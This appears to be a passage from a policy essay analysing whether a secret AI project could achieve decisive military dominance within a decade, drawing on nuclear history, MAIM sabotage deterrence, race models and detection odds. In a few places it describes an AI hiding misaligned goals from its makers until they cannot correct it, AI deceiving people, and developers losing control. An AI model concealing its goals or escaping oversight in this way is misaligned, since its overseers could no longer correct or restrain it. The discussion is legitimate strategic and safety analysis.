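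*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* is the most pessimistic. It argues that nuclear weapons only give a country time to build more resilient ones, and that a country without comparable AI would be too slow to build them. Winter-Levy agrees that relative speed is critical. If AI progress produced military advantages faster than rivals could adapt, there could be dangerous periods in which one side was exposed.

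### The case against

A defender doesn't need to match the leader's technology to make an attack too risky. It can add launchers and decoys, let junior officers fire if they lose contact with the capital, or automate retaliation. Goldstein and Salib describe an extreme version in which a weaker state hides a nuclear stockpile in a remote place and threatens to detonate it there. If enough bombs exploded, the smoke might cool the whole planet and ruin harvests everywhere. Missile defence would be useless because the state wouldn't need to launch any missiles. Such measures would make accidental war more likely, but a country that feared losing its independence might adopt them anyway.

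AI could also help the side that is hiding. The Modern War Institute suggests that AI could insert false images into satellite data or control underwater drones that imitate a missile submarine. A country would need capable AI of its own to do this, but if open-weight models stay only months behind the leading models, most nuclear powers will have it.

Armies also adopt new technology slowly. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mainly on adoption. Winter-Levy argues that armies would be slow to adopt even a sudden breakthrough, because testing new systems and rewriting plans would take much longer than inventing the technology. An army that skipped the tests would put its country's cities at risk by relying on equipment it had never used.

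Even if deterrence held, the leader would gain a great deal. American nuclear weapons didn't prevent Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion didn't threaten the survival of the United States. Goldstein and Salib think a country with far better AI could win many wars like this, where no nuclear power's territory is at stake. Its rivals would lose much of their influence abroad but could still defend themselves at home. That would change the balance of power but fall well short of the "complete world domination" in Bostrom's definition.

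### Fast progress and loss of control

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence would give one state a decisive military advantage only if it both brought an extremely rapid leap in military power and defeated nuclear deterrence. If progress were gradual, rivals could see who was winning and intervene, or keep up as the technology spread. Secrecy might keep rivals from intervening, but Katzke and Futerman doubt that anyone could hide a project of this size.

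Very rapid progress is also when a developer is most likely to lose control of its AI, meaning that it can no longer stop the AI from acting in ways nobody intended. Methods that restrain one system may not work on a much more capable one, and the developer would have little time to invent better methods. Katzke and Futerman argue that the conditions for a decisive advantage make loss of control more likely, and also more harmful because the AI could by then overpower armies, but they don't estimate how likely it is.

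The link between faster progress and loss of control makes it harder for any one party to end up in charge, because a state that lost control of its AI would not hold the advantage. Suppose faster progress raised the chance of building a decisive AI from 20 to 60 per cent but lowered the chance of keeping control of it from 90 to 30 per cent. The chance of doing both would be 18 per cent either way. The real figures could be better or worse, and AI might itself speed up research into control. But anyone who relies on an extremely fast intelligence explosion to overcome nuclear deterrence should also account for its effect on control.

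Katzke and Futerman also warn that the few people who controlled such an AI could overpower their own government, for example in a coup. A company would probably have to overpower its own government first, because it has no nuclear weapons, satellites or army of its own, and the government can send police to its data centres.

### Means that nobody can list

A superintelligence might use none of the methods discussed so far. Winter-Levy accepts that AI could invent something nobody can foresee. Few military planners in 1935 would have listed an atomic bomb among the ways to destroy a city. So we can't prove that a superintelligence would fail by finding a flaw in every method on a list.

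A superintelligence might not succeed. "It will think of something" can be said of any goal, including impossible ones, so it is no evidence of how likely success is or how long it would take. The atomic bomb was a surprise, but the first test came more than six years after the discovery of fission in 1938, and the United States had to build enormous factories first. An unknown weapon might need factories too. Unknown inventions could also help the defender, though a defender with weaker AI would probably make fewer of them.

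Goldstein and Salib say the most common mistake in discussions of AI is to underrate how much it could change, and the second most common is to imagine an AI that can do anything. The Modern War Institute quotes a comparison that makes the second mistake, likening a country with superintelligence to the Spanish conquistadors who defeated the Aztecs. The Aztecs could not have predicted Spanish weapons, but the Spaniards arrived with those weapons ready to use, and they were also helped by tens of thousands of local allies and a smallpox epidemic.

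The argument that a superintelligence could use unknown methods is most convincing when those methods could work with things that already exist, such as computer networks, commercial laboratories or people who can be deceived. Rivals would then see no construction to warn them. If a method required new industry, even a superintelligence would have to wait for factories to be built and machines to be delivered.

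### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

For four years, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, so the Soviet Union could not have retaliated with its own. The United States still did not come to dominate the Soviet Union, which suggests that a large technological lead does not lead to domination by itself.

At first, the United States had very few bombs. The table uses the Department of Energy's official figures for the early stockpile (DOE 1993), which the Energy Secretary released in 1993, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013). Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher numbers, including 32 for 1947 and 235 for 1949, but shows the same late growth.

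| Year | Bombs, official count | What American planners were considering |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | Bombing industry and cities, in general terms |
| 1946 | 9 | Pincher: attacks on the oil industry in 17 cities |
| 1947 | 13 | Broiler: 34 bombs on 24 cities |
| 1948 | 50 | Halfmoon: an emergency plan that included defending Western Europe |
| 1949 | 170 | Harmon Report: the effects of bombing 70 cities |

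The Air Force would also have had trouble delivering the bombs. Battle (2026) reports in *Atomic Cowboys* that in 1947 the Air Force had only 22 bombers that could carry them. Some crews would have had to fly one-way missions because their planes lacked the range to return. Information about targets was often old or wrong, and the United States had no spies inside the Soviet Union before 1949.

Secrecy made the planning worse. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission kept the bombs and guarded information about them so closely that Broiler's planners assumed at least 100 would be available. There were about 50 in June 1948. A covert AI project could cause the same problem for its own government, because the armed forces can't plan around a weapon they don't know about.

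Even a successful attack might not have brought surrender. The Harmon Report, described in Gentile's *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (2000), found that bombing 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of the country's industry but might strengthen its people's will to fight. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union could have overrun much of Western Europe. By Battle's figures, it had 175 divisions of its own and 75 from Eastern Europe in 1948, against fewer than 20 American and European ones.

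Some officers still wanted to attack first. In a classified memo, Admiral Ralph Ofstie argued for a preventive nuclear war. In 1947 a board that had studied the atomic tests at Bikini recommended being ready to strike before an enemy could do serious damage, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that President Truman should consider the recommendation. Two of the best-known public calls for preventive war came only in 1950, after the monopoly had ended. Navy Secretary Francis Matthews spoke of starting a war "to compel cooperation for peace", and the Air Force removed General Orvil Anderson from his post for advocating a preventive attack.

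Truman never adopted the idea. He wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." According to CrimeReads, the day after the attack on Nagasaki he ordered that no more atomic bombs be used, and his officials later complained that the country had no policy on when to start an atomic war.

American threats achieved little during the nuclear monopoly. In September 1945 Secretary of State James Byrnes reportedly threatened to pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket if the Soviet foreign minister didn't stop stalling. The Soviet Union later tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* notes that Truman expected great political benefits from the monopoly but did not foresee how strongly Stalin would react to the bombing of Japan.

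The suggestion that the United States could have dominated the world with its first atomic bombs therefore seems overstated. By the time it had a large stockpile, its nuclear monopoly was ending. A superintelligence might help its owner build an arsenal faster by designing better factories as well as better weapons. But unlike the United States in 1945, its owner would face rivals that already had nuclear weapons.

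### What would the winner do?

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern asks supporters of an AI race what they would do after winning it. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, he supposes that the United States develops human-level AI a year or two before China and shows it to the world. China declares an emergency and races to catch up. The United States could hack China's AI projects, bomb them, share the technology, or enjoy faster growth until China had its own. If the United States grew by 10 per cent a year and China by 3, one year would improve the American position by only about 7 per cent.

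Gwern thinks the winner of an AI race should ask what it would do with its lead, as the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have done once it was clear that Germany and Japan had no serious rival project. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured bombing Moscow at once. Gwern says this could at least in theory have preserved American supremacy, but was never going to happen. He also rejects the idea of asking the AI for a plan, because it might only propose things the winner had already refused to do.

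A party that kept its lead secret would have more time, because nobody else would know they needed to catch up. But it would eventually have to choose between secrecy and threats. To coerce a rival, it would have to show that it could destroy the rival's weapons, and the rival could then move its submarines, add decoys or put its missiles on high alert. If the leading party stayed silent to keep its advantage, it could dominate only by attacking.

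Lalwani imagines telling an American president that AI has located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. The president would have to believe this and then launch hundreds or even thousands of nuclear weapons in an untested attack. Most elected leaders would probably hesitate. Winter-Levy adds that even overwhelming technology doesn't guarantee obedience, since the United States lost to much weaker opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan.

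A dictator or a small group of conspirators might be less cautious than Truman, especially if AI had made an attack seem clean and certain to succeed. Human reluctance also would not restrain an AI that acts for itself.

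## What would rivals do if they knew or suspected?

Rivals would have the strongest reason to act before a lead became decisive, while their own weapons still worked and the project was unfinished. They would probably have to act on incomplete evidence. Suspicion alone could therefore cause a secret project to fail, and it could also lead rivals to act against a country that had no such project.

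### Acting on suspicion

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often inaccurate. Two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it would win a war. Rendall and his co-authors add that fear of a disarming first strike could make a state quick to attack in a crisis, even if the fear was unjustified. Rivals' actions therefore depend more on whether their leaders think superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence than on whether it really could.

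*Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) describes the United States and China as facing a "trust dilemma", in which each would prefer both to hold back but will race if it believes the other is racing. Suppose a government gives a value of 3 to both sides holding back, 2 to racing alone, 1 to both racing, and 0 to holding back while its rival races. Racing looks better to that government if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to race. If it fears conquest and lowers the last value to −7, the threshold falls to just over 11 per cent.

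Detection time therefore depends on the rival's fears as well as on the project's secrecy. A government might ignore a rumour about a new fighter aircraft but act on an equally weak rumour about superintelligence. Secrecy also makes such fears harder to calm, because a government that lets no outsiders inspect its work can't show that the fears are unfounded.

Katzke and Futerman think Chinese planners who believed the United States was close to superintelligence would have to choose between permanent subordination and military action. The planners might try a cyber attack or a limited strike on data centres and chip factories, hoping it would be too small to start a nuclear war.

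### Threatening to sabotage the leader

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) builds a strategy on this threat, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. The name is modelled on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which each side could destroy the other even after being struck first. Under MAIM, any state that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect them to sabotage its project. If every state expects this, none should think the attempt worthwhile.

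Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), rivals threaten to sabotage a project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in mutual assured destruction. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. A rival would begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyber attacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat works even if nobody can trace the sabotage, because the developer still risks losing its project. But a developer that blames a failed training run on its own software won't know it is being warned to stop.

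Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are easy targets. The largest data centres are hard to put underground because of their size and heat, security at most laboratories is poor, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting the data centres, laboratories and chip supply would take time and effort that a developer needs for research.

China might target the supply of chips. The historian Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, suggests that China's leader, Xi Jinping, could reasonably fear that the United States will act while it is still ahead. He thinks China's most obvious response would be to take control of the Taiwan Strait and the chipmaker TSMC. China might be able to do this without invading, by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and challenging the United States to resist. This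 would do little to stop a project that already had its chips.

Attacks on nuclear programmes have had mixed results. Syria did not rebuild its reactor after Israel bombed it, but Iraq responded to a similar attack by hiding and expanding its weapons programme. A threat to attack visible projects gives a determined government a reason to hide its next one.

Researchers at RAND led by Iskander Rehman raised a more basic objection. A state threatened with sabotage may as well carry on with its AI programme, because giving in would end the programme and the sabotage might fail. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful, because the state would have to spend money on protection and might choose less dangerous methods. They add that if it also refused to negotiate, its rivals would know its intentions. Their reply is a good argument that sabotage could slow a project down,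 but it gives less reason to think that the threat would stop a state from starting one.

The threat could also become more dangerous as security improved. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum favour deterrence over racing, partly because it slows both sides down, but they warn that projects may become very hard to hack or sabotage covertly. Rivals could then threaten only missile strikes, and would have to choose between bombing a nuclear power and doing nothing.

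### What a rival would have to see

MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses an earlier proposal to enforce a ban on dangerous AI with air strikes. The proposal assumes that outsiders can recognise some level of progress and stop it there, before AI becomes smarter than people. MAIM depends on the same assumption. To know when and where to act, a rival would have to find out:

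- whether a project exists and where its chips are
- whether the chips are working towards superintelligence or serving customers
- how close the project is to the point where sabotage would come too late
- whether an attack has stopped the project, or the developer is running a copy of the model elsewhere.

Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that mutual assured destruction works partly because a nuclear attack is a clear red line. Hendrycks and Khoja propose that the red line for AI should be fully automated research, rather than research in which AI only helps. But even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR could only roughly estimate how much faster the company's models were improving. Full automation should be easier to recognise than a partial speed-up, but only for someone who can see whether humans or AI are doing the research.

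In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025) gives several reasons why foreign intelligence would struggle to track a rival's progress. Outsiders can see chips and data centres most easily, but a new algorithm may matter as much. Progress may come in bursts too quick for spies to report. The United States alone has at least a dozen laboratories developing leading models, some with several sites. Spying also causes alarm, because measuring a rival's progress looks much like stealing its methods. And governments can spread false information to make their projects look less advanced.

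Arnold's main example is DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because the company had needed far less money and hardware than its American competitors. The example shows that outsiders can misjudge what a company will achieve with its chips. But DeepSeek was catching up with OpenAI and released its model publicly, so its success doesn't show that intelligence agencies would overlook a project in the lead.

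A government with poor information can attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Arnold imagines American officials noticing that China is stockpiling advanced chips and concluding that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. The United States sabotages the service, and China retaliates. Or American spies might miss a new kind of model that gives China superintelligence first.

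A government that lowers its risk of missing a dangerous project usually raises its risk of attacking a harmless one, and vice versa. Suppose one in 20 suspicious projects is a bid for dominance. The table compares two governments. The first attacks on weak evidence, which 90 per cent of dangerous projects and 10 per cent of harmless ones produce. The second waits for strong evidence, which 50 per cent of dangerous projects and 1 per cent of harmless ones produce.

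| Evidence the government requires | Dangerous projects it misses | Share of its attacks that hit harmless projects |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10 per cent | 68 per cent |
| Strong | 50 per cent | 28 per cent |

A government that thought losing the race would be ten times as bad as an unnecessary attack might attack even on weak evidence. Arnold describes how this could escalate if each side expects the other to attack as soon as it suspects a breakthrough, since each would then have a reason to attack first.

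Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but say the same is true of any race to superintelligence. Without MAIM, governments would still be tempted to sabotage each other, and a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even prefer war if it could neither disrupt its rivals nor steal their models. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM would reduce the danger by having governments discuss red lines, escalate in steps and accept inspections.

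Hendrycks and Khoja also think rivals would have time to react. David Abecassis, another critic, suggested that automated research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, but they answer that most projections range from months to years. Chan and colleagues' figure of 17 months for a tenfold speed-up fits that range, though a rival could use only the time left after it noticed.

Hendrycks and Khoja also don't think that red lines must be precise. American generals have never said exactly which cyber attacks would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But everyone would notice if the power went out, whereas a company can cross a line in its research without any outsider knowing. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that governments would fear each other with or without their strategy. Still, AI research is hard to observe, which is a reason to doubt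 that sabotage would stop a well-hidden project.

### Inspections that help an opponent

Inspections could reduce both kinds of error, but inspectors who see enough to be confident that the other side is complying may also learn of weaknesses that their own government could exploit in a crisis or a war. If one side needs more access than the other can safely give, they can't reach an agreement, even if both would like one. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this problem to explain why arms control is so rare, and *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies their argument to AI.

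In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit the site, and they could also have spied. The two sides never agreed on a number, and they disagreed about other points too. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that needed these inspections.

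The problem is worse when permitted and forbidden work look alike. A missile silo has one purpose and a satellite can see it. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may contain commercial secrets. Daley places AI data centres between these cases. They are large and use a lot of electricity, but the same chips can be used to serve customers, train a new model or do work for an intelligence agency. To check that a training run stayed below an agreed limit, inspectors might need to know how many chips a site had, how they were connected and how busy they were. From this they could also learn how quickly the country could gather computing power in an emergency and how its best laboratory trained its models.

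The threat of sabotage makes openness even riskier. A complete list of data centres reassures a rival that no chips are unaccounted for, but the rival could also use it to choose targets. Hendrycks and Khoja want rival projects to remain "visible and vulnerable to each other". A state that didn't trust its rivals to hold back would have good reason not to share such a list.

Chips that use cryptography to report how much computing they have done, without revealing what they computed, might make inspection safer. But Daley warns that AI could extract more from such reports than the inspected country meant to give away. A series of totals might show how often a laboratory ran experiments, and the inspectors' government could keep the data until it had better tools to analyse it. A country worried about this would report less, and its rival, now less certain, would ask for more. Daley says it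 is still unproven that monitoring can show a hostile state that a country is complying without revealing anything else. He also sees little reason for the leader to take part if it expects its lead to bring lasting dominance.

### What models of races predict

A state that discovers a rival's project could also try to go faster at the expense of safety. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman used a mathematical model to study whether knowing a rival's progress makes this more likely. Each team starts with a capability x and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so its performance is x − s, and the team with the highest performance always wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's safe win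 is worth 1 − η, where η (eta) is the level of enmity. It ranges from just above 0 for teams that hardly mind losing to 1 for teams that think losing is as bad as a disaster.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, show what this model implies for two teams. If both know that the leader's capability is greater by Δ (delta), then:

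leader's safety = Δ/η, up to a maximum of 1

The follower is willing to cut safety until a risky win is worth no more to it than letting the leader win. The leader then keeps as much safety as it can without falling behind. If enmity is 0.8 and the lead is 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, which leaves a 50 per cent chance of disaster. If the lead shrinks to 0.2, that chance rises to 75 per cent.

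When each team knows only its own capability, a very capable team can be careful because it will probably win anyway. Whether ignorance is safer depends on how much capabilities vary. When η is 1 and capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 4, the risk of disaster in the model is about 23 per cent if both teams know the gap and 8 per cent if neither does. If capabilities vary only between 0 and 1, the risk is about 67 per cent either way.

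Emery-Xu and colleagues drop the assumption that the best performer always wins. If k₁ and k₂ are the two teams' performances, the first team's chance of winning is:

P(first team wins) = e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

The number m, called decisiveness, measures how reliably better performance wins. A team that is ahead by 0.5 has a 62 per cent chance of winning when m is 1 and a 95 per cent chance when m is 6. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

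They find that when m is high, it is more dangerous for teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. When m is low, it is safer. In their illustration, the switch happens at m = 6. When luck matters a lot, cutting safety does little to improve a team's chances, so teams that know where they stand become more careful. Teams that don't even know their own capability are at least as careful as teams that know only their own.

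Decisiveness here concerns who wins the race, not how much power the winner gets. The argument for a secret project implies a high m, because a fast intelligence explosion would turn a lead of a few months into a very large one. If so, learning that a rival is close behind would make both sides less careful. If progress is slow and depends heavily on luck, openness is safer.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effects of openness and secrecy with two historical cases. The United States gave its satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, then hurried to catch up. South Africa's secret nuclear programme set off no such race, although American suspicions did lead to an embargo on nuclear fuel. This case is weak evidence that secrecy is safe, since few of South Africa's enemies in the region could have built a bomb anyway. In the models, a team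 can respond to a rival by changing how careful it is, but not by stealing the rival's work, sabotaging it or starting a war.

### Would fear of disaster hold them back?

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that rivals wouldn't slow down together even if superintelligence might destroy everyone. In Tan's model, the first state to deploy the technology takes almost everything, and a disaster does damage D to both states, whoever causes it. A state that expects its rival to deploy anyway faces D whether it waits or not. Its decision therefore depends only on the gain from being first, however large D is.

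This result applies to a race that has already begun. The trust dilemma shows how much this matters. In the last column of the table, every outcome in which somebody races is worth 6 less, to represent a shared risk of disaster.

| Outcome for a government | Value without the risk | Value with the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides hold back | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 2 | −4 |
| Both sides race | 1 | −5 |
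| Its rival races alone | −7 | −13 |
| Suspicion above which racing looks better | 11 per cent | 47 per cent |

The risk of disaster makes a government much more patient if it only suspects that its rival is racing. But if it is certain, it will race too, because racing leaves it 8 points better off with or without the risk. Tan cites a similar result from a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which restraint can last if states choose it before the race and think a disaster would hurt them more than being first would help them. Mistaken evidence that a rival has started can therefore do great damage, because it removes the reason for holding back.

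### The German bomb and the missile gap

The United States has twice sped up a dangerous weapons programme to beat a rival that was not really racing. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable, because chemists in Berlin had discovered fission only months earlier. But in 1942 the German government decided against a large bomb programme because its experts thought a bomb would take too long to affect the war. The Americans didn't know this and expanded their own project that year. In 1947 *Newsweek* quoted Einstein as saying that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb."

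Fear of a German bomb had helped start the American project. In late 1944 an American intelligence team found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but work at Los Alamos went on. By then Stalin had started a small project of his own, partly, in Holloway's view, because of a report about German research.

The second mistake was overestimating how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union had. The Soviets tested one successfully in 1957, more than a year before the United States, and Khrushchev said that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the US Air Force thought the Soviets might have hundreds by 1959. By 1961, when the Americans discovered their mistake, they had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Soviet secrecy had hidden how few missiles there were, which made Khrushchev's bluff believable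 and led the United States to arm faster.

Fear of a missile gap explains only part of the American build-up. The United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965, so it built most of them after learning that the gap didn't exist. Either the programme had become hard to stop or the government had other reasons to want the missiles. Intelligence agencies sometimes underestimate rivals too. The first Soviet atomic bomb and Iraq's enrichment programme both took most of them by surprise.

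The Soviet Union made a similar mistake about biological weapons. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, but Soviet officials assumed that it continued in secret. This was one of their reasons for setting up Biopreparat, a covert biological weapons programme of their own.

Rendall and colleagues judge that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American crash programme meant to beat a Chinese one would again be a race against an imagined rival. It could also give China the same reason to start a programme that the American bomb gave Stalin.

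## How does the ten-year limit shape the possible outcomes?

Rivals can stop a hidden project only if they find it early enough to respond. Let D be the time from the start of the hidden phase until the project has decisive capability. Let S be the detection time, which starts at the same moment and ends when a rival has evidence it will act on. Let R be the time the rival then needs for an effective response. A secret win requires:

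D < S + R

Suppose a project needs five years to succeed, and a rival gets convincing evidence of it after three. The rival stops the project in time if its response takes one year, but not if it takes three.

R depends on the kind of response. A rival that has already broken into a project's computers might sabotage it within days. Building a comparable AI or protecting nuclear weapons against a new kind of attack could take months or years. The Soviet Union took its first official step towards a bomb in September 1942 but didn't test one until August 1949, so R was almost seven years. The American project took only three years to build a bomb, but the United States never reached decisive capability during its monopoly, so the Manhattan Project wasn't a secret win in this sense.

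### A hidden phase of one year or ten

The table shows the chance that a project avoids detection for long enough, if the risk of detection is the same every year.

| Hidden phase (D) | Rivals' response time (R) | Time the project must stay undetected | Chance, at 30 per cent detection risk a year | Chance, at 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Immediate | 1 year | 70 per cent | 90 per cent |
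| 1 year | 4 months | 8 months | 79 per cent | 93 per cent |
| 3 years | Immediate | 3 years | 34 per cent | 73 per cent |
| 10 years | Immediate | 10 years | 3 per cent | 35 per cent |
| 10 years | 3 years | 7 years | 8 per cent | 48 per cent |

Nobody has measured the real rate, so the two rates are illustrations. A constant rate is also an assumption, since the risk is probably higher while a project is buying chips, and higher still if it starts to build weapons.

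Uncertainty about the yearly risk of discovery makes ten years of secrecy more likely than the average risk suggests. If the yearly risk is equally likely to be 10 or 30 per cent, the chance of staying hidden for ten years is about 19 per cent, compared with about 11 per cent if the risk is exactly 20 per cent. Most of the 19 per cent comes from the possibility that the project is hard to find, with a yearly risk of only 10 per cent.

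Extending the deadline may not help a hidden project much either. Suppose a project has a 10 per cent chance of finishing in any year in which it escapes detection. That figure is too high for a new project, which could hardly finish in its first year.

| Years allowed | Chance of finishing undetected, at 30 per cent detection risk a year | At 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17 per cent | 31 per cent |
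| 10 | 19 per cent | 42 per cent |
| 20 | 19 per cent | 47 per cent |

At the higher risk of detection, a second decade adds almost nothing because rivals would nearly always have found the project in the first. The deadline matters more for a project that is hard to detect.

The ten years don't all have to be secret. A company could work in public for nine years and in secret for the last one, which gives it much better odds than a project that hides from the beginning. The short hidden phase makes D smaller. But the nine public years would also let rivals recruit spies, plan sabotage and build up their own AI programmes, which probably makes R smaller too.

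### What a short hidden phase gives up

One year of secret work is hardly enough time to gain decisive power. Chan and colleagues calculate that research would need 17 months after full automation just to reach ten times today's pace. Building satellites to track submarines or interceptors to stop missiles would take years more. To finish in one year, a project would have to start with more advanced AI than the calculation assumes, then gain power using what already exists, such as computer networks or people it could deceive.

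A secret project would also need to have its chips at the start. The covert project in the AI Futures Project's scenario has so few chips that it needs about fourteen years, which is too long even for the ten-year case. A large developer has enough chips to go faster, but its data centres are in known locations. So the organisations that could finish the hidden phase fastest are mostly ones that rivals already watch.

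Safety tests also take time. If a one-year project finds serious faults that add another year of work, its chance of staying hidden to the end falls from 70 to 49 per cent, assuming a 30 per cent risk of detection each year. Its leaders would therefore have a strong reason to judge the faults less serious than they were.

### What haste does to safety

Much of the safety work concerns alignment, or making an AI's goals match what its makers intend. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo said he doesn't expect anyone to solve alignment in a few months, because a capable AI with the wrong goals might understand that its makers would correct it, and hide those goals until it no longer had to. So its makers couldn't rely on seeing a failure, fixing it and trying again, as they can with ordinary software.

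Developers might also change their methods several times on the way to superintelligence, and each change could force them to repeat tests or abandon a training run. Kokotajlo compared this burden to seat belts and airbags, which make a car more expensive but are necessary for safety. Making AI safe also takes extra time, and he thinks even a decade would probably be too short if only humans did the research.

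AI could do much of the safety research itself. If it did ten years' worth of that work in one year, a hurried project might be as careful as a slow one. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) accept that this might work but call it an irresponsible gamble. Solving the problem may require an AI too powerful to use safely. The researchers would also have to apply methods developed on systems that couldn't overpower humanity to systems that could, and they might get only one chance to find out whether the methods still worked.

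Secrecy adds to the difficulty because it limits who can look for mistakes. A METR researcher described an assessment of several AI companies on the blog Planned Obsolescence. For months, only a few people at METR could see and discuss everything the companies had shared. When they could talk to more of their peers, many new considerations came up. A covert project could not hold that wider discussion.

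Whether a hidden project should hurry depends on how likely it is to be caught. Suppose its makers have a 30 per cent chance of keeping control of their AI if they finish in one year, and 70 per cent if they take three. If the risk of detection is 30 per cent a year, the chance of both staying hidden and keeping control is 21 per cent for the fast project and 24 per cent for the slow one, so the makers gain little by taking longer. If the risk is 10 per cent a year, the chances are 27 and 51 per cent, so they have much more reason to take their time.

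### Six ways the decade could end

The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* sorts scenarios by whether AI research speeds itself up or levels off, and by whether one actor dominates development or several compete. The table also accounts for secrecy, control and the ten-year limit, so it lists more outcomes, which can overlap or follow one another.

| Outcome | Conditions |
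|---|---|
| One hidden winner | D is less than both ten years and S + R, and the makers keep control |
| Open race with a narrow lead | Rivals know about each other and keep going, and one is slightly ahead |
| Several powers of similar strength | Followers keep up, through leaks, imitation or their own research |
| Loss of control | Capability grows faster than the makers' ability to restrain it |
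| Negotiated slow-down | The main powers agree to wait and can check on each other |
| No superintelligence | Research, computing power or data falls short for ten years |

One party gaining decisive power in secret requires more conditions to hold than any other outcome. The most plausible candidates are a large developer whose final year of progress goes unnoticed, or a small team with a much more efficient method that nobody else finds. Either would still need a way to defeat nuclear deterrence without years of visible construction.

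An open race could also produce a dominant power if progress were fast enough to widen a small lead, but that power would not be secret. The "Take-Off" scenario in the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes developers neglecting safety under competitive pressure while AI systems with the wrong goals pose severe risks.

Several powers could reach superintelligence at about the same time and then become unequal. *Introducing Plan A* gives an example in which the American economy grows by 150 per cent a year and the Chinese by 100 per cent. If they start at the same size, the American economy is nine times the size of the Chinese after ten years. Everyone could see this happening, and the weaker side might threaten war long before the ten years were up. If superintelligence arrived in year nine, such a gap would have much less time to open.

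Developers can lose control of the AI in any of these situations. A covert project could meet the ten-year limit and still end with no human in charge. Outsiders might first learn of the project from what the AI did after its makers lost control, when there would be the least time to help.

If there is no superintelligence after ten years, the claim is false, but a hidden project might still be running. With a 10 per cent risk of exposure each year, a project that needed twelve years would have a 28 per cent chance of staying hidden throughout. The missed deadline would therefore be a poor reason to stop looking. Rivals might also have spent the decade racing against a project that didn't exist.

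### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a negotiated slow-down is *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Without the agreement, it would have arrived in 2030, according to the group's announcement, *AI 2040*. Kokotajlo summed up the plan in four principles: buy time, make AI research transparent, spread AI widely, and keep progress reversible.

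Under the plan, each country regulates its own companies, but both governments can see what the companies are doing. Developers may train more capable systems only in data centres that the other side can monitor, and only up to a limit that both governments raise together. They publish everything except the weights, as Kokotajlo told Axios. By the mid-2030s they have AI as good as the best human experts, and stop there for several years.

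The human-level systems then work on alignment inside guarded data centres, with connections so slow that copying out the weights would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries watch them and report anything suspicious to people. If the research succeeds, governments begin to hand some powers to AI around 2040, including a veto over the use of nuclear weapons. If it doesn't, the pause can continue. Even with the slow-down, change would be very fast by ordinary standards. In the scenario, the economy grows by about 85 per cent a year in the early 2030s, and only 8 per cent of Americans are in paid work a few years later.

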